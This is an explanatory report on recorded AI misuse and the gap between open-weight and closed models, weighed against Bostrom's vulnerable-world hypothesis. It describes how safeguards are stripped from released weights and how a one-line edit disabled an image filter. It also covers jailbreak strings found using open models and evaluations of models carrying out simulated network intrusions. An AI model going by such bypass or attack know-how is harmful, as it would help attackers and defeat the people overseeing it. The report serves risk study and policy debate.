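# Recorded misuse of AI since near-frontier open-weight models appeared, and what it says about the vulnerable-world hypothesis

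## What are near-frontier open-weight models, and what would a vulnerable world be?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it and nobody can recall it. Since 2023, companies in the United States, China and Europe have released many such models, some of them near-frontier, meaning only a few months behind the best systems available. Over the same years, people have used AI of all kinds to break into computers, defraud strangers, spread propaganda and make sexual images of people without their consent, and a few have sought its help with violence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a civilisation that keeps inventing things without knowing in advance which ones it can survive. He hypothesised that at some level of technology, devastation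 becomes almost certain unless the civilisation has unusually strong prevention and governance. The misuse recorded from 2023 to December 2026 provides some of the first real evidence on whether this holds for a powerful technology that anyone can copy.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. These numbers determine how strongly each part of the network responds to the parts before it. Training is expensive and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The finished list is a file, and anyone with that file and some freely available software has the model.

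Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Customers of these closed models can send requests and get answers, but they can't get the weights. Developers of open-weight models put the weights on a public website. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

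Smaller open-weight models run on a good laptop, but the strongest need enough hardware to limit who can run them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model, the strongest open-weight one as of early December 2026, as "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about three terabytes, or about twenty times the memory of a single Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip. A person without such machines has to rent them or go through a hosting company, which could in principle notice what the customer is doing.

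*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists the controls a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, filter requests and answers, ban accounts, fix weaknesses once they are found, and withdraw the model. These measures all depend on control over access, which the developer permanently loses once the weights are public. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the released weights, but people who have the weights can remove it. The altered copies, known as uncensored models, circulate on the same websites as the originals, where download counts give some idea of the demand.

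The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), testers found ways past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the effort required varied. Between two models released six months apart, one took experts forty times as much effort to defeat as the other. The developer of a closed model can still keep improving its imperfect safeguards, whereas a determined user can permanently remove those of an open-weight model.

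*Uplift* is how much better, faster or more widely someone can do harm with a model than with the tools they had before. *Marginal risk* is the harm that releasing a model's weights adds to what closed models, search engines and older tools already make possible. If a fraudster writes convincing letters with an open-weight model but could have written the same letters with a closed chatbot, the uplift may be large while the marginal risk is close to zero. However, where closed developers block a subject effectively, a weaker open-weight model that answers freely can add more risk than a stronger closed one.

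### The releases, and how far behind they were

Open-weight models came near the frontier in image generation before they did in text. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, about four months after OpenAI showed its closed model DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Stronger open-weight image models followed, including SDXL in 2023, FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs in 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image in 2025. Exposure, the time during which people able and willing to do harm had access to a capable enough model, therefore began earlier for images than for text, and on cheaper machines.

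A language model's distance from the frontier can be measured in several ways. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, uses the most direct one. It counts the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a common index of general ability and the day the weights of an open model with the same score became public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, makes a similar comparison using its own tests, as in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For hacking alone, there are AISI's figures and those of the research group Epoch AI, which Alexander Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

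| Date | Model and developer | Distance behind closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | about 8 months, taking GPT-3.5 as the match | Meta's own tests |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days | Raschka |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 days | Raschka |
| July and August 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 6 to 10 months in hacking, the range for open-weight models of this period | AISI |
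| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 5 months on short hacking tasks | AISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | CAISI |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 days | Raschka |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6 to 7 months in hacking, as of October | Barry |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 days | Raschka |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days | Raschka |

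A near-frontier model matches what the best closed models could do within roughly the previous year, and every model in the table qualifies. Llama 2 is the weakest case because Meta's tests put it close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on general knowledge but well behind it on programming, and OpenAI had already released GPT-4. The later gaps each follow an OpenAI launch. GPT-4o came out 71 days before Llama 3.1 405B, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, came out 130 days before DeepSeek R1.

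These figures compare public releases, and a laboratory may have had a stronger model in private for months. They also depend on the index used. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service in October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka's longer-running index puts it level with Fable 5.1. The gap also grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a month had passed without a better open-weight model.

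Most of the leading open-weight models since 2025 are Chinese. Two American releases in October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Beam from the start-up Reflection, narrowed the gap. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western model other than these two. No single government could therefore have stopped the releases in the table.

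### The gap in hacking ability

General indexes mix mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, much of which has little to do with harm. AISI's July 2026 study is more useful here because it measured a dangerous skill directly, in two ways.

The first set of tests consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

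The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about twenty machines and a chain of 32 steps from first entry to final goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around twenty hours to finish it. The evaluators gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking ability even when it was new.

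From these results, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose result on the long attack suggests a lag of more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It may also have slightly underrated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

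The open-weight models stood out for their low price. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro 28 cents. A model that is some months behind but forty times cheaper may well be the better tool for an attacker who can try thousands of targets and needs to break into only a few.

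AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, a few days before its weights were due. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) began with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model is given a flaw and has to build a working attack on it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which Kimi K3 never achieved and the American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

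On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-run bank. TechInformed reported that Moonshot still released the weights, under its own licence.

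The evaluators switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, and the public cannot do that. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The difference between what criminals can get from closed and open-weight models is therefore smaller than the difference in their scores, and on some tasks the open-weight model may be more useful to them.

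The most recent measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June, five months before Kimi's weights came out. Neither model finished the hardest network. AISI thinks the gap between open-weight models and the frontier has broadly held, while the capability available to everyone has risen. The lag gives defenders time to prepare, but the level of public capability matters more for the risk of catastrophe, because even with a constant lag, a fast-moving frontier puts much stronger tools in public hands every few months.

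### What is known about biology

The worst outcomes are easiest to imagine in biology, where there are fewer measurements. CAISI reported how far GLM-5.2 lags behind the frontier in overall ability and in hacking, but not in biology. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. That puts it nearly level with them on a written exam, which doesn't test laboratory work.

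CAISI also asked the models sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The graders assessed whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test measures safeguards rather than uplift.

AISI's *Trends Report* offers a rough cross-check. The best models overtook people with biology doctorates on AISI's open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and in late 2025 AISI put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If biology follows the general pattern, open-weight models did the same by some time in 2025. This is an inference, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

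### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can be put back, because, as Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes more to luck than to caution.

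Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nobody knew it would be this hard in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of a chain reaction. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any capable student could have destroyed a city, and Bostrom argues that no ban on physics or on glass would have held for long.

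The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", Bostrom's term for the present state of the world. First, states cannot watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary so widely that some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

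Type-1 vulnerability is the kind in the paper that bears on open-weight models. It arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the acts of this residual make devastation extremely likely. The other types concern states with reasons to strike first, damage that accumulates from many small acts, and accidents nobody foresaw. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to count as Type-1. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same group could use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release.

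The expected toll is roughly the number of people who have the means, times the share who would use them, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths per success. If a hundred million people had the means and one in a million would use them, a hundred would try. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Bostrom doesn't need to assume that people in general are wicked. Publishing the weights of a capable model increases the number of people who have the means. Pessimists and optimists disagree mainly about uplift, that is, whether publication also increases the chance of success or the deaths per success.

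Bostrom's paper does not discuss open-weight models, but one of its proposals is similar to keeping models closed. To reduce biological risk, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that DNA synthesis machines need not be for sale. Offering access to a closed model is like providing that service, while releasing a model's weights is like selling the machine.

The urn metaphor is misleading in one respect, because developers don't have to draw blindly. They can examine a model and change it before publishing it. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Such choices help only if every developer near the frontier makes them, since one careless release is enough to undo the benefit. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks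 it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also stresses that a vulnerable world is not doomed if it can build the protection it needs.

### How many deaths count

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. No recorded misuse of AI comes close to that level of harm, and none was likely to within a few years, so we would learn almost nothing from a test at Bostrom's threshold.

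This report therefore uses a much lower threshold for mass-casualty misuse: an attack by people outside a state's armed forces that kills at least 100 and to which AI made a real contribution. The 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway would fall below that threshold. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained chemists and a wish to kill on a vast scale, killed fewer than twenty people. A threshold of one death would include ordinary murders in which the killer had consulted a chatbot, and these would be little evidence of whether a small group can now do what once took an army. With a threshold of a million, there would be nothing to observe until it was too late to learn from it. Attacks that kill at least 100 people do happen without AI, so a change in their number could in principle be detected, but 100 deaths is still some twelve million times smaller than the event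 the hypothesis is about.

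## What did pessimists and optimists predict would happen?

Bostrom's hypothesis concerns technology in general and has no deadline, so a few years of AI misuse can't settle it. People who argued about open-weight models from 2023 onwards made more specific predictions, though these were often less specific than they sounded. To check a prediction, we need to know what its author expected to happen, who would do it, how bad it would be and by when. We also need to know whether the author thought open weights would increase the harm or expected much the same harm from closed models.

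### Warnings about released weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made a detailed early case for keeping some models closed. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they warned that releasing certain highly capable models, which they expected in the near future, might do enough damage to outweigh the benefits. They defined extreme risk as a risk of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. In a footnote they cited a scale from Shevlane and colleagues, with examples such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That death toll is at least a hundred times the 100 deaths that define mass-casualty misuse.

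The warning rested on a prediction by Seger and colleagues that publishing increasingly capable AI models would help attackers more than defenders. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to have the opposite effect, because many people can find and fix its flaws, whereas flaws in a model take a lot of research to find and are hard to fix. People with the weights can remove safeguards and can also add dangerous abilities through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. Attackers also learn about weaknesses they would otherwise have struggled to find.

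They had some evidence for this. Anyone could switch off the safety filter on Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Researchers had also used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made closed models, including GPT-4, obey harmful requests. If that generalises, an open release can weaken the safeguards on closed models too, and a study that looked only at how people use the open model would miss part of the harm.

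The paper gives no date. It advises assuming that the next generation of models could cause extreme harm, which is a rule for acting under uncertainty and not quite a forecast. It also allows that a model too risky to release at first might become safe to release later, as society's defences improve.

For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...* (2023), a study of whether open release could help people obtain pandemic viruses, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues asked 17 volunteers to pose as bioterrorists and question Llama 2 and an uncensored copy of it. No volunteer got enough information to obtain the target virus, though one came very close. The researchers still predicted that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were.

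Their argument needs two premises. The first is that removing safeguards is cheap. By their figures, training the largest Llama 2 model would have cost an outsider roughly $3–6 million in rented computing, while making the uncensored copy cost $200. The second, which they extrapolated from past progress, is that future models will tutor well enough to guide people without the right training through the work. They conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release did more harm than good, but added, "Future models will," without saying which models or when.

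### Biology within two to three years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a timeframe in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. He described a six-month study with biosecurity experts of the steps in making a biological weapon that require specialised expertise and cannot be found on Google or in a textbook. The models of the day could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the models of two to three years later, between July 2025 and July 2026, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would supply all of them unless suitable guardrails were in place.

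Amodei was predicting a capability by 2026, not an attack. He gave no probability, and his prediction assumed that guardrails were missing. A year without attacks therefore wouldn't refute him, and neither would a closed model that refuses to help, because its guardrails are still in place. Open-weight models provide a better test, since anyone can remove their guardrails. Amodei named them as one way around responsible developers, if powerful enough ones became available, along with stealing a model and building one from scratch. Whether his prediction was right therefore depends on how much an uncensored near-frontier model could help a would-be attacker by the middle of 2026.

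### Hacking forecasts with odds attached

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, makes forecasts without being committed to either the pessimists or the optimists. It uses a probability scale shared by British intelligence analysts, on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50% and "unlikely" 25–35%.

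In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It also estimated how much each kind of attacker would gain at each stage of an attack. Unskilled criminals would gain most in phishing and other ways of tricking people, somewhat less in writing malicious software, and nothing in lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next inside a network). The report described more sophisticated uses of AI as unlikely before 2025 and probably limited to attackers with expertise, money and good data. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

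The headline forecast is a weak test. The NCSC wrote that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively, but attacks can increase for many other reasons. They might also stay level while attackers and defenders both use AI heavily. The estimates for each stage of an attack are a better test because they could prove too high or too low. For example, if novices had begun moving through company networks with AI's help by January 2026, the estimate for that stage would have been too low.

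In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC judged advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to stay involved. One well-documented attack of this kind could count against the forecast but would not prove it wrong, since "unlikely" leaves a chance of about one in three. Several independent ones would be hard to reconcile with it. It is unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027 itself.

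In the same forecast, the NCSC expected defenders to split into those who kept pace with AI and a large number who were more vulnerable. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. The time between the announcement of a software flaw and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. It also expected that capable open models would probably make it easier to build specialised tools for both attack and defence.

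### Fears for the elections of 2024

Warnings about elections were prominent but imprecise. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, which draws on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The report warned that false information, which AI was making easier to produce, could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments. Seger and colleagues had already cited CounterCloud, an experimental system that found political articles by itself, published replies to them and invented journalists to promote the replies.

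A warning about AI and elections might mean only that propagandists would use AI, which was close to certain by then. It might also mean that AI propaganda would change who won or whether the losers accepted the result, which is far more serious and far harder to establish. People who gave these warnings often didn't say which they meant. The Forum's ranking also doesn't distinguish between open-weight and closed models.

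### Marginal risk, step by step

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked what people who gave such warnings were comparing open models with. The 25 authors, who included academics and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models. One of their examples, using AI to find software flaws automatically, shows how the steps work.

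1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. In the example, lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to search programs for flaws they can exploit.
2. Establish the risk that would exist without open models. Skilled attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. They also had a built-in advantage, since an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to worry about all of them.
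3. Establish the existing defences. Software makers can run the same tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws. They can also layer their protections, so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In February 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. A closed model might not have stopped them either, because searching for flaws is also what honest security researchers do, and a developer may struggle to tell the two apart.
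5. Ask how easily defenders can respond to whatever risk is left. Language models can improve fuzzers and help watch running systems for signs of attack. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

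They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion depends heavily on the last step, and a pessimist could accept the first five while doubting that those assumptions would last. It is also narrow, because they treated writing malicious software as a separate threat that needs its own analysis, and complained that debates about "cybersecurity" tend to lump such threats together.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion when they applied the same steps to sexual images made by altering pictures of real people. They found considerable marginal risk and documented harm to victims. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but it took skill. Once someone has fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, a complete beginner can use it. The models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, and users can easily get around the safeguards.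 Kapoor and colleagues expected people to keep misusing the models already in circulation even if future models had robust safeguards. They thought the best remaining defences were to remove the images, and the models built to make them, from the platforms that host them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of the analyses incomplete. One was the study of pandemic agents by Gopal and colleagues, which in their view had not established what the risk would be without open models. They noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. A lack of evidence for marginal risk also does not show that the risk is low, although optimists can easily make that inference. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review that Kapoor and Bommasani co-wrote, found that research on AI and biological risk was at an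 early stage and often speculative. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still made no systematic comparison with existing tools and closed models.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, and that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its second step also uses a world without open models as the baseline, but a developer may instead compare a new model with everything that people can already download, including last month's open-weight release. Each release then seems to add very little risk, even if ten of them together add a great deal.

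### Stronger defenders and better defences

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known industry case for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 open letter released with Llama 3.1. He wanted people to judge a model's harm against what anyone can quickly find with a search engine. He also argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large companies could hold small attackers in check because they have far more computing power. That argument can be tested, at least for hacking and fraud, but it works less well for biology, where a defender's computing power does not stop a virus that is already spreading.

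Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that a significant change in what AI can do might make open release unsafe (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 he was emphasizing a different danger. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported his warning about a few companies, institutions or governments controlling advanced AI. Preventing such control may be a good reason to accept some misuse, but his warning isn't a prediction that there will be little of it. Both Zuckerberg and Amodei were recommending policies that suited their companies, since Meta was giving its models away and Anthropic was selling access to closed ones.

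Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took a position between the camps in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He thought most technology leaves people better off but that advanced AI might well be an exception, and he proposed speeding up the technologies that protect people. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), grouped these into biological, physical, cyber and information defence. He claimed that defence can win if enough people build it, so a disaster might show only that they hadn't built enough. The follow-up opens with a scene of a well-defended world in 2042.

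In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They argued that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but a spam filter can examine the email when it arrives. If they are right, misuse should grow at a pace that existing institutions can mostly handle, with no sudden jump when a more capable model appears.

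The US government's position on policy was closer to the optimists'. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open models in his executive order of October 2023, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered it in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it advised the government to gather evidence and be ready to act on it.

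This was more a bet that warning signs would appear in time than a forecast of low harm. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, questions that bet. It warns that, without systematic testing, people might discover a dangerous capability only after a model has been released and misused. It adds that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". The report proposes releasing more capable models only as developers show them to be safe, and does not support a general ban.

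### Putting numbers on biological risk

Most of these authors gave no probabilities. To get some, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The main question was how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then reconsidered their answers assuming that AI had reached certain levels of ability by early 2026.

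| Situation | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row included protection against jailbreaks and a legal requirement to keep the weights of frontier models closed. The 0.4% figure is for all the safeguards together, so we can't tell how much of the reduction the experts credited to closed weights. It also applies only if governments have banned open-weight releases of frontier models, which they haven't.

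Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the institute and the research group SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, that result raises the experts' estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. However, the test consists of written questions about experiments, and later evidence from a laboratory suggested a lower risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters about a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without language models. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with models to complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

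The answers behind these medians varied widely. In the first round of that survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, so part of the risk was unrelated to terrorism. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attackers acting alone. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and to plan attacks. It puts the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

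Forecasts like these are precise but very hard to test, because even at 1.5%, the odds are about 65 to one against such an epidemic in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, used a lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an AI-driven event by the end of 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which together imply about a 15% chance by 2031. But the forecasters were thinking mostly of cyber attacks and of AI errors in critical infrastructure, so this is only partly a forecast of misuse.

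Experts in the same survey also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, which is closer to Bostrom's idea of devastation. The median estimate of the chance by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly.

### Where the two sides disagree

Pessimists and optimists could agree that nobody can recall released weights, that users can remove the models' safeguards, and that open image models have made sexual abuse easier. Seger's group and Zuckerberg started from opposing positions, but both accepted that the right policy may change as models become more capable. The low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found for software flaws in 2024 is also compatible with Seger and colleagues' fears about later models.

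Pessimists and optimists disagreed about whether attackers or defenders would gain more as the models improved. Seger and colleagues expected attackers to gain more, while Zuckerberg expected defenders to keep their advantage. In biology, they disagreed about whether a lack of information holds attackers back. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet for finding the relevant information, and suggested that the real obstacles might come later in the process. Gopal and colleagues had already argued that the information need not be new, because a model that acts as a patient tutor makes a difficult project seem feasible and so changes what people attempt. Laboratory trials can test whether such a model improves people's skills, but it is much harder to find out whether it also leads more people to try.

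The two sides also disagreed about when to act. The NTIA wanted evidence before restrictions, whereas Gopal and colleagues thought evidence in the form of a pandemic would come too late. This disagreement is partly about values, so no record of misuse could resolve it completely.

Several of the best-known statements are too vague to be proved wrong as worded. "Future models will" can always refer to the next model. Amodei's "substantial risk" might mean 10% or 60%, and Zuckerberg could decide for himself what counts as a "significant change" in capability. The table therefore restates some predictions so that evidence could count against them, which makes some more precise than the originals. It leaves out the epidemic forecasts for 2028 because one year is hardly enough to test them.

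| Prediction | Who and when | Deadline | Role of open weights | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guardrails, AI can supply all the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack | Amodei, July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | One of several ways around guardrails | Experts still find essential steps that models without safeguards cannot supply |
| Releasing more capable models gives people without the right training access to agents that could kill millions | Gopal and colleagues, October 2023 | None | Essential | Novices with an uncensored near-frontier model do no better in the laboratory than novices with a search engine |
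| Open release of highly capable models helps attackers more than defenders, with extreme harm possible | Seger and colleagues, November 2023 | "Near future" | Essential | Defenders with open-weight models fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them |
| Cyber attacks grow in volume and impact; novices gain most in phishing and nothing in lateral movement | NCSC, January 2024 | January 2026 | Not singled out | Attacks do not grow, or novices use AI to move through networks |
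| AI-assisted false information undermines the legitimacy of newly elected governments | World Economic Forum, January 2024 | January 2026 | Not singled out | Disputes over results are no more common than before, or have other causes |
| Open models add little risk in the search for software flaws while defenders keep better tools | Kapoor and colleagues, February 2024 | None | Essential | Many break-ins use flaws that attackers found with open-weight models and would otherwise have missed |
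| People go on making sexual images with image models already released, whatever safeguards later models have | Kapoor and colleagues, February 2024 | Continuing | Essential | This misuse falls sharply or moves to closed models |
| Large defenders hold off small attackers who have models of the same generation | Zuckerberg, July 2024 | None | Essential, because release gives everyone similar models | Small groups with open-weight models repeatedly defeat well-funded organisations |
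| Advanced cyber attacks still need skilled people; full automation is unlikely | NCSC, May 2025 | 2027 | Help both attack and defence | Several documented advanced attacks run from start to finish without a skilled person |
| Cybercrime losses in the FBI's figures rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | End of 2026 | Not singled out | Losses stay near $21 billion or go far beyond $31 billion |

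## Has AI increased hacking, and have defenders kept up?

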